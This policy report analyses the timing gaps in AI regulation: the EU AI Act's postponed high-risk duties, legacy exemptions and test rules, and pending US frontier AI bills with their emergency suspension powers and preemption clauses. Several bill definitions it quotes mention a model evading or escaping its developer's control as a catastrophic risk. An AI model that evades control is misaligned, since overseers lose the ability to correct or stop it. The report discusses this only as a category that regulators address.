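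Only part of the Act works like a permit law. The maker of a hiring tool will have to assess its own tool, declare that it complies and register it, but no official has to approve it first. AI in a product such as a medical device usually needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an outside organization approved by a government to inspect products. In both cases the law will forbid sales of systems that do not meet its requirements, so it matters what applies until companies and inspectors can tell whether a system meets them.

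### The timetable before and after July 2026

The table compares the Act's original dates with those in the amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

| What starts | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The European Commission's power to fine the developers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
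| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for new systems | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same marks, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the Act | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
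| At least one supervised test program for AI (a *regulatory sandbox*) serving each country | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | Unchanged |

For a year, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the Commission could not fine them for breaking. The FDA had similarly held off enforcing its e-cigarette rule. But the EU's legislature wrote the delay into the law, so opponents could not argue, as the American health groups did, that an agency had rewritten the statute.

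### What had to exist first, and what was late

The requirements for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose and allow a person to oversee it. The EU leaves the details of how to test for this to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to use a standard, but if they do, the authorities presume that they meet the requirements it covers. The Commission had asked for the AI standards by April 30, 2025, but none was ready by then.

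In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided, to save time, that if a draft standard did well in its public enquiry, they would publish it without the usual formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

CEN-CENELEC brought forward the planned publication of its quality management standard by almost six months, but the new date was still two days after the duties the standard supports were originally due to start. The standard tells a company how to organize its design, testing and record-keeping. When the draft went out for comment on October 30, 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* gave the publication date as January 31, 2027. By June 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* gave it as August 4, 2026. The standards bodies adopted the text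 on July 12, and it was to take effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

A published standard gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has reviewed it against the Act, found it satisfactory and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Quality management is one of ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards, so a company that followed only the quality management standard would still have to work out for itself how to check its training data for bias.

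Each member state also had to name authorities by August 2, 2025, some to police the market and others to approve the inspectors, which the Act calls notified bodies. A country that was late in naming the second kind could not approve any inspectors. *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, reports that businesses and other groups raised both the missing standards and the late authorities in the Commission's consultations. The amendment's preamble repeats these complaints, which is good evidence that the problem existed, but it gives little indication of the problem's size because it does not count the late countries or the missing inspectors.

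The Commission also missed the Act's February 2, 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines were still drafts in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A few days before the duties were due to begin, a company unsure whether they covered its product still had no final guidance.

The amendment eases the shortage of inspectors by letting existing notified bodies for medical devices and certain other products assess the AI inside them, if they have already shown the necessary competence. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act within 18 months, by late January 2028. The preamble describes this as a power that lasts 18 months, but the article itself sets only a deadline for applying. The duties for products do not start until August 2028, so if the preamble is right, the power will expire six months before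 most manufacturers need it, and a body whose application is still pending may have to stop. If the article means what it appears to mean, a body that applies on time can probably continue, much as American waste sites did on the basis of their applications.

### From a readiness trigger to fixed dates

The European Commission proposed the postponement in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on November 19, 2025. Under its proposal, duties for stand-alone systems would start six months after the Commission issued a decision confirming that companies had enough support to comply, and duties for products would start twelve months after it. If the decision came late or never, the duties would start anyway, on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for products. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that the existence of standards would not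 by itself have started these periods. The Commission had to decide that the support was adequate, and it could count its own guidelines as support.

If the Commission had issued its decision on March 1, 2027, stand-alone systems would have had to comply from September 1, 2027, and products from March 1, 2028. A decision after June 2, 2027 would not have changed the compliance date for stand-alone systems, because the latest date allowed would have come first.

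Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, dropped the decision and kept only the latest dates. This removed any chance of an earlier start and changed what companies and standard-setters stand to gain from finishing early.

Many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that will have to follow them. Under the Commission's plan, finishing a standard would have brought those companies' duties closer, so they had a reason to prolong the work, at least until the latest possible start date was near. The Commission would have faced lobbying over when to issue its decision. A small company could have had as little as six months' notice, and one that prepared earlier might have paid for compliance long before its competitors had to. The plan's advantage was that the duties would have waited until the support for meeting them was ready, unless the latest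 start dates came first.

When duties start on a fixed date, companies have more time to use a standard if it is finished early, and must meet the duties without it if it is late. Companies on the committees therefore have a reason to finish, much as American industry had a reason to want the EPA's land-disposal rules on time. The standards bodies' shortcut is some evidence for this effect, because they announced it four weeks before the Commission proposed the postponement, when the August 2026 date was still law.

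Companies have less reason to prepare for a fixed date if they expect it to move. The EU has now moved this one, and a company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 did worse than a rival that counted on a delay. The rival may count on another delay in 2027. The preamble justifies the fixed dates by the need for legal certainty and tells the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time, but nothing happens if it fails.

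The first postponement was settled very late. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on May 7, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they signed the text on July 8, and it appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) describes the publication as coming "at the very last minute". For eight months after the proposal, companies had to either prepare for a date that the EU would probably change or ignore one that was still binding. If the text had taken effect a week later, the high-risk duties would have started without the standards, as the American permit rule for e-cigarettes did in 2016.

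### A hiring tool released in November 2027, or in January 2028

The Act has a legacy exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start. For a hypothetical program that ranks job applicants by their résumés, the duties start on December 2, 2027, because hiring is on the list of sensitive uses.

If the maker sells the program to its first European employer on November 15, 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply. The maker needs no risk-management system, no documented checks of the training data for bias and no registration. The exemption covers every "operator" of the system, including the employers who use it, so they do not have to assign a trained person to oversee its rankings, for example. If the first sale is on January 15, 2028 instead, all these duties apply from that date.

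The amendment exempts systems by "type and model", so one lawful sale before the cut-off protects every later sale of the same design. The maker could sign up one customer in November and thousands more over the following years under the same exemption. The first customer would not have to pay, because the Act counts free supply as placing a system on the market. The protection has no end date for private employers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a program intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A city government's hiring tool will then lose its protection, while the same tool at a private firm may keep it.

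The exemption ends if the maker makes a significant change to the design, a term the amendment does not define. The preamble to the 2024 Act equates it with *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies or alters its intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older systems, because whether a change is unplanned depends on what the maker planned in its first formal assessment, and the November program never had one. The amendment's preamble also leaves unclear whether a minor change ends the exemption, because one sentence protects a design that "remains unchanged" and another removes protection only after a "significant" change.

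| What the maker does after December 2, 2027 | Likely effect on the November program |
|---|---|
| Sells it to 500 more employers | The exemption continues |
| Fixes a bug or redesigns a menu | The exemption almost certainly continues |
| Retrains it on recent applications for the same purpose | Unclear, and probably depends on how much its rankings change |
| Replaces the language model inside it | The exemption probably ends |
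| Adapts it to decide promotions or dismissals | The exemption ends, because the purpose has changed |

These are inferences from the text, and the Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification that may settle some of them. Until then, a maker that wants to stay exempt is safest leaving the program alone. That is a bad incentive when a change would make the rankings fairer, because retraining the program to correct a known bias could subject the maker to the whole list of duties.

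The exemption does not lift the Act's bans, which apply whatever the release date, so neither version may infer a candidate's emotions from a video interview to score them. Data-protection and discrimination law also apply to both. Some employers may refuse to buy an exempt program because they want the paperwork that comes with a compliant one. The January maker also cannot easily argue that its program is not high-risk. Under the Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it performs only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless it profiles people, as a program that scores applicants does.

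The December 2027 cut-off is a year away, so it is too early to tell from release dates whether makers are timing launches to it. The rush of tobacco reports before the 2011 cut-off suggests some will. An AI company would need only one customer to meet its cut-off, whereas a tobacco company had to file a report for each product.

### General-purpose models from before August 2025

Some of the Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* notes, and the amendment did not change this.

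This exemption is weaker than the one for hiring tools because it expires, but it may last as long as many of the models do. Leading developers replace their best models within months, so most models released before August 2025 will have few users by the time the duties apply to them. Some could remain in use under a newer version number. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treated further training by the same developer as part of the original model's life, so an updated model can keep the original's release date.

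Two well-known releases are weak evidence that the cut-off mattered little to the largest developers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, three days after the cut-off, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. OpenAI could have had two more years to comply by launching GPT-5 a week earlier. The evidence is weak because both companies had agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, no developer risked a fine for another year, and GPT-5 may not have been ready in July. A better test would compare the number of models released in Europe in July 2025 with the number in other months, including releases by small developers, for whom the paperwork costs relatively more.

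The duty to mark AI-made images, sound, video and text has the shortest extension. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market six months, and the legislators cut this to four. Generators released before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, and any released from August 2 onward had to comply at once.

### Live facial recognition: forbidden until a country legislates

The Act leaves most high-risk AI free of new duties until 2027 or 2028, but it prohibits one police use by default. Since February 2, 2025, police may not use live facial recognition in public places to identify people unless their country has passed a law allowing it. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, keeps this rule.

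A national law can allow use for only three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. Police need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without permission if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if it is refused. They must also assess the effect on people's rights and register the system, though in an emergency they can register it later.

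If a country does nothing, the ban stays in place indefinitely, so a slow legislature keeps the public protected and the police without the tool. The ban suits a use that governments can restrict but whose effects they cannot easily undo, since they cannot restore the anonymity of everyone who walked past a camera. It works partly because it restrains public employees, who have more to lose from open defiance than Brazil's soy farmers had.

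The Act treats searching for a face in recorded video as high-risk rather than forbidden. It will require police looking for a suspect this way to get authorization from a judge or similar authority, but the EU postponed that requirement to December 2027. Until then, police need no authorization under the Act to scan a recording of a crowd, even though the Act already forbids them to scan the same crowd live without a national law allowing it. Data-protection law and national law still apply to the recording.

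### Real-world tests: approved after 30 days of silence

The Act has the reverse rule for companies that want to test a high-risk system on real people before selling it. Under Article 60, the company sends a test plan to the national market authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. Where national law does not allow approval by silence, the company must wait for an answer. A test can normally last up to six months and be extended once for six more, and participants usually have to give informed consent.

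The amendment replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 60, so the 30-day rule survives. The rule used to cover only systems on the list of sensitive uses, but it now also covers AI in medical devices, toys and other products in the first group of EU safety laws, though the separate rules on testing those products still apply. A regulator with few staff could therefore approve a test by not reviewing the plan within 30 days. The time limits and the consent rule reduce the risk, and the authority can still inspect a test or stop it. If a country has not named an authority, a company has nobody to send its plan to, so the 30 days never start.

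The legislators set a different rule for cars, aircraft, machinery and other products in the second group. The Commission had suggested voluntary agreements between itself and interested countries, but the adopted text, a new Article 60a, lets a country allow tests only after it has written a framework for them and notified the Commission. The company and the authority must agree on a plan. The article carries over most of the conditions of Article 60 but leaves out the one containing the 30-day rule, so a test of a self-driving car is not approved automatically if the authority fails to respond. The division is sensible because a bad braking test can kill someone in seconds, whereas the danger of a bad hiring test is that it misleads an employer for six months. Americans drafting approval rules for frontier AI also have to decide whether a missed deadline counts as approval.

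For now, makers of stand-alone systems have little use for the approval route. Until December 2027 the Act lets a company sell a hiring program to every employer in Europe without any high-risk assessment, so the company has no strong reason to ask permission to test the program with a few of them. The national sandboxes, which are capped pilots with closer supervision, are not due until August 2027, four months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

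### The arguments over the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause. Industry's main argument was that companies could not comply with requirements that nobody had yet turned into tests. The requirements are in the Act itself, however, and the standards are optional. A company can design its own tests, and the maker of a stand-alone system can usually assess it without an outside body. But a company that designed its own tests would be guessing how an authority would later read the law, and could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover if it guessed wrong.

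The argument for postponement is stronger for products, because a manufacturer that needs a certificate cannot get one through its own effort if no inspector is available. Yet the EU postponed the duties for products by 12 months and those for stand-alone systems by 16.

The Commission argued that starting on time would raise costs and slow innovation. It estimated that its whole package, which would also simplify paperwork for mid-sized companies, would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, but the share due to the delay is unknown. It did not prepare a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options that could "meaningfully be tested and compared". One obvious alternative to test was fixed dates, which Parliament and the Council later adopted in place of the Commission's readiness decision.

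The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal altered neither the requirements nor the range of systems they cover. But because of the legacy exemption, moving the date also changed which systems the Act covers. A hiring program released in November 2027 would have had to meet every requirement under the original date, but under the new one it may never have to.

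More than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions signed an open letter in November 2025 opposing the wider package of digital reforms. They objected to the delay because people would go on losing jobs, loans or benefits through the decisions of systems that nobody had checked. European data-protection and equality law already applies to those decisions, as defenders of the delay can point out, but it mostly helps people after they have been harmed. A rejected applicant also rarely knows that a program ranked them, let alone that it was biased. The high-risk duties would have required the maker to look for bias before the harm occurred.

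A related criticism is that the delay rewarded governments for missing their own deadlines. But starting on time would not have punished those governments. In countries without a working authority, nobody could have enforced the duties, and companies that complied anyway would have borne the cost.

The EU had options between enforcing the duties without standards and postponing them. For general-purpose models, it did not wait for standards. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that developers could rely on until standards were ready. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. The Act also lets the Commission write its own technical specifications for high-risk systems when standards are late. Defenders of the delay can reply that writing these specifications would also have taken months, and that the code covered a few dozen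 developers, whereas the high-risk rules cover thousands of companies in very different trades.

In January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Telling a candidate that software is ranking them does not require a harmonised standard. Parliament and the Council instead postponed the high-risk duties as a block. Lewis Silkin reports that they did keep a rule the Commission had wanted to drop, which requires companies to register systems they have judged not to be high-risk.

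The legislators could also have shortened the legacy exemption. They left in place a 2030 end date for systems that public authorities use, but the reasons for the delay don't explain why systems that private employers, banks and insurers use should have no end date. Standards that arrive in 2027 would help the maker of an older hiring program as much as the maker of a new one.

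## Frontier AI in the United States: reviews without a permit law, and the bills of 2026

No federal law in the United States requires a permit to release an AI model. During 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless used export controls and requests to developers to remove or delay some *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. Congress was still drafting bills that would authorize government reviews of these models. The EU, by contrast, had a finished law covering them that it was not ready to apply.

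### The reviews of 2026

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then the White House had mostly dismissed worries about AI and national security and had tried to override state AI safety laws.

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the evaluation of frontier AI models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that took two Anthropic models off the public market. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, but they can also cut off Americans, because a company that sells access online cannot easily tell which customers are foreign.

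OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and the government cleared it in July. In August the administration settled on a voluntary framework for these reviews but did not publish it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

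### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The administration says it does not license models. Trump ruled out licensing in the June order, the August framework is voluntary, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after a request it could have refused. The export controls rest on powers Congress granted long before chatbots existed.

Critics answer that a government request is hard to refuse when the government has just taken a competitor's models off the market. Hashim and colleagues say a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

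What happens to a company that refuses a review shows whether the review is a request or a license. OpenAI did not refuse, so its case fits both accounts. Anthropic's case is better evidence for the critics because the export controls were compulsory. But the controls show only that the government can remove a model, not that it would do so because the developer had declined a review.

Chinese companies also waited for approval before launch, though the written rules did not clearly require it. But China's regulator publishes the names of the services it has accepted, and applicants can now use a national standard to prepare. An American startup cannot read the August framework, so it cannot find out what reviewers look for or how long they may take. It would also struggle to challenge the process in court, because a developer that agrees to wait has no order to contest.

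In 2026 the government used these reviews to hold back models that no statute banned. It could do so because an older power covered part of the activity. This is the reverse of the FDA's non-enforcement, which allowed e-cigarettes that a statute banned. The administration says models need no permits, so in its view the gap period has not begun. If the critics are right, the gap began in June 2026 and will last until Congress passes a law and a regulator can apply it.

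### Three bills in December

As of December 4, three serious bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress. Hashim and colleagues note that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ most in what a developer needs before a release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER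 Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the default would be permissive except in emergencies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

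Under the MONITOR Act, the effect of the gap depends on when the approval requirement starts. If it started before the regulator could decide applications, no company could lawfully release a new frontier model, while older models would presumably stay on sale, much as existing waste sites stayed open in 1980. If it started only once the regulator was ready, developers would have a reason to release whatever they could beforehand. The bill relies on independent organizations to verify models, so they would also have to be ready.

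An earlier proposal raises the same problem. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted developers to join a federal evaluation program before their models entered interstate or foreign commerce. Developers could not join until the government had set up the program.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors will have to introduce all three again, and can change the starting dates when they do.

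### The July FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

The first version of the FRONTIER Act shows how much of a gap depends on drafting. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

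| When | What would start |
|---|---|
| On enactment | Emergency orders to suspend a model; a public report with each new or substantially changed model; reports to law enforcement within 24 hours of incidents that threaten lives; the override of state laws |
| 180 days | Federal rules on company safety frameworks, on licensing outside evaluators and on what counts as a substantial change; channels for reporting incidents to the Commerce Department |
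| One year | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor and file a disclosure statement |
| One year after the first outside evaluator with spare capacity gets a license | Very large developers must hire a licensed evaluator |

A *large* developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A *very large* one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A well-funded newcomer could therefore spend $20 billion on a model and avoid the licensed evaluators until its revenue was high enough.

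The duty to publish a safety framework would not depend on the regulator. The bill itself lists what a framework must contain, including how the company sets risk thresholds, secures its models and responds to incidents, so companies could write one even if the 180-day rules were late. The audit would not depend on the regulator either, because the auditor needs relevant experience but no license.

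The disclosure statement is more of a problem. It contains only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, but from the first anniversary a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without one on file. The Commerce Department must prescribe the form and set a fee, but the bill gives no deadline for either. If neither existed on the anniversary, every large developer would be breaking the law and face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The companies could easily afford that, and a court would probably excuse them, but a clause starting the ban 90 days after the form became available would avoid the problem.

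The July bill sets no fixed starting date for the duty to hire a licensed evaluator. The one-year period before the duty applies would begin only when the Commerce Department had licensed an evaluator with room for a client. The European Commission's first plan for postponing its AI duties also tied them to readiness, but it included a latest date. The July bill does not, so if the department never licensed an evaluator, the duty would never take effect.

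Suppose the president had signed the bill on March 1, 2027:

- The licensing rules are due on August 28, 2027, and the office publishes them on time.
- It licenses the first evaluator on March 1, 2028.
- Very large developers have until March 1, 2029 to hire an evaluator.
- Evaluators must report at least every six months, so the first report could arrive as late as September 2029, two and a half years after the signing.

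If the rules were instead 386 days late, the average delay Gersen and O'Connell found for federal agencies, the first report could arrive in the fall of 2030.

Licensing a single evaluator would start the deadline period for every very large developer, even if that evaluator had little capacity. A company that could not find an evaluator by the deadline could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Some waste-site owners had a similar problem in 1985, when they could not buy the insurance they needed.

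### Emergency orders before there is an office

From the first day, the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, even though the office meant to advise on such decisions would not yet exist. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate.

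A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. If the Secretary issued no final order within the 45 days, the model could return to the market, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts. An understaffed department could therefore lose a suspension by being slow, as could happen in Texas with self-driving cars.

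The procedure would also be looser before the office was ready. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has already published methods for judging the risk. It would probably have none in the first months, so an order could rest on a written explanation alone. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot veto an order. If nobody held that post yet, a developer could argue that the order was invalid, but the Secretary could easily prevent this by appointing someone.

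Knowing when to act would be harder. The channel for developers' reports, including large developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally, would not be due for 180 days. Evaluators would have to alert the Secretary to an imminent danger within 72 hours, but none would be licensed at first. Early orders would therefore depend on public reports, intelligence and what companies volunteered.

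Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. In exchange, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could no longer use export controls for that purpose. It could probably still use them for other reasons, such as keeping a model from a foreign military, and companies and officials would no doubt disagree about the real reason for a given control.

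A separate bill by Representative Ted Lieu would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. The department could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed both this bill and the July FRONTIER Act as written, it would have to reconcile the department's power with the FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure.

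### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June. Under it, CAISI would evaluate models before release, but a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. This resembles approval by silence, except that CAISI could not block a release even if it finished on time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. A new office has the least capacity in its first years, so most models would probably reach the public before CAISI had finished evaluating them.

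An advantage of the blueprint is that an unstaffed regulator could not freeze the industry. Its weakness is that only the public would bear the consequences if CAISI were late, and a developer might prefer the delay. OpenAI proposes to address this with liability for severe harms, but the Institute for Security and Technology finds that the blueprint states liability as a single principle, without a workable standard. Liability also works poorly for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the company could pay.

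Anthropic set out its ideas in June, and in October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the June ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

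The harm thresholds in Anthropic's leaked bill are close to those in the July FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The main difference is that under Anthropic's bill the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend it. A court could halt a model for 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

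*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

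Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved, since the government took two of its models off the market in June. A court would protect developers from an official who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons. But the department would bear the burden of proof. In its first year it would have few experts to testify, no published methods and no experience with such cases, and it would face some of the best-funded companies in the world. The July FRONTIER Act handles this better by letting the Secretary act for a short period before having to justify the decision.

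Outside evaluation could start sooner under Anthropic's draft, because evaluators would register with the department and certify themselves instead of waiting for licensing rules. Texas shortened its gap for self-driving cars in the same way, by asking companies to certify their own compliance. The drawback is lower audit quality. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the department could never set standards for auditors, so an arrangement that might be acceptable for the first year would become permanent.

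### What 18 months means for AI

Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that AI's *time horizon* was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time.

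If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times in eighteen months and grows 32-fold. The table applies the same calculation to the other waiting periods in the bills, starting from a time horizon of 27 hours.

| Wait | Doublings | Growth | Projected time horizon | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.6 | About 3 times | 84 hours | 2 |
| One year | 3.3 | About 10 times | 272 hours | 7 |
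| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 864 hours | 22 |

If the trend held, the tasks models can complete would grow from ones that take a person most of a week to ones that take about five months before most of the SAFE AI Act applied. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within limits. If that power is among the delayed measures, it would take effect only after the growth shown in the table.

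The projection could be wrong by a wide margin. METR put the time horizon at about one hour in March 2025, and going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling about every 4.2 months. That slower pace would give a 19-fold increase in 18 months. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, since the later tasks were harder. Growth could also slow if chips or money run short, or speed up as AI does more AI research.

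The calculation supports only the point that a regulator writing rules at the start of the 18 months would be writing them for much weaker models than those it would have to review at the end. METR's figure describes mostly software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. A time horizon 32 times longer also does not make a model 32 times more dangerous, since someone planning a cyberattack might gain a great deal from the first two doublings and little from the next three.

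Congress could not close this gap just by choosing an earlier date. The average federal rulemaking takes 511 days by Wu's figures, so the SAFE AI Act's 18 months, about 548 days, is realistic. The 180 days in the July FRONTIER Act look optimistic for three sets of rules that must all go through public comment. Congress could better shorten the gap by immediately starting the duties that need no rules. A company can report a dangerous incident or admit a government evaluator before anyone has written a testing standard. The July FRONTIER Act does some of this by requiring a public report with each new model from the first day.

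### If state laws lapse first

Several states have regulated frontier AI while Congress debated. California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed the RAISE Act and Illinois has SB 315. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject (*preemption*). If it does so before its own requirements take effect, neither the state nor the federal rules apply to developers in the meantime.

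The July FRONTIER Act could have left a gap between state and federal rules. It would have overridden state laws immediately but given large developers a year before they needed a federal safety framework. During that year, California could not have required companies to keep their frameworks or report incidents to the state, and the federal reporting channel would not have been due for six months. The public report required with each new model would have filled part of the gap, but not for models already in use. A company without a framework could also have left the report's sections on framework-based risk assessments almost empty.

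The wording of the override is also unclear. States could not "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting. The word "enforce" suggests that existing laws would lapse, while "new" suggests that they might survive. Hashim reads the bill as overriding the California, New York and Illinois laws. If courts instead let existing laws stand, there would be no gap in California, but companies and the state would probably spend much of the first year arguing about whether its law survived.

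Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that the sponsors matched the override to the functions the federal law would take over. The subjects match closely, but the override would take effect before the federal duties begin. Supporters of an early override can argue that companies should not have to follow several state regimes while preparing for a federal one, and that developers which have already published frameworks are unlikely to take them down. Both points have some force for the largest companies. But a state law matters most when a company would rather not comply, and postponing the override until the federal duties began would add only a year of paperwork, which would be cheap for firms with billions in revenue.

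Other proposals would have gone further.

| Proposal | Month in 2026 | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a House draft | June | Overrides laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | July | Overrides new duties on developers in three areas |
| Senate draft | September | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | October | Overrides laws in similar areas and stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
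| SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | December | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

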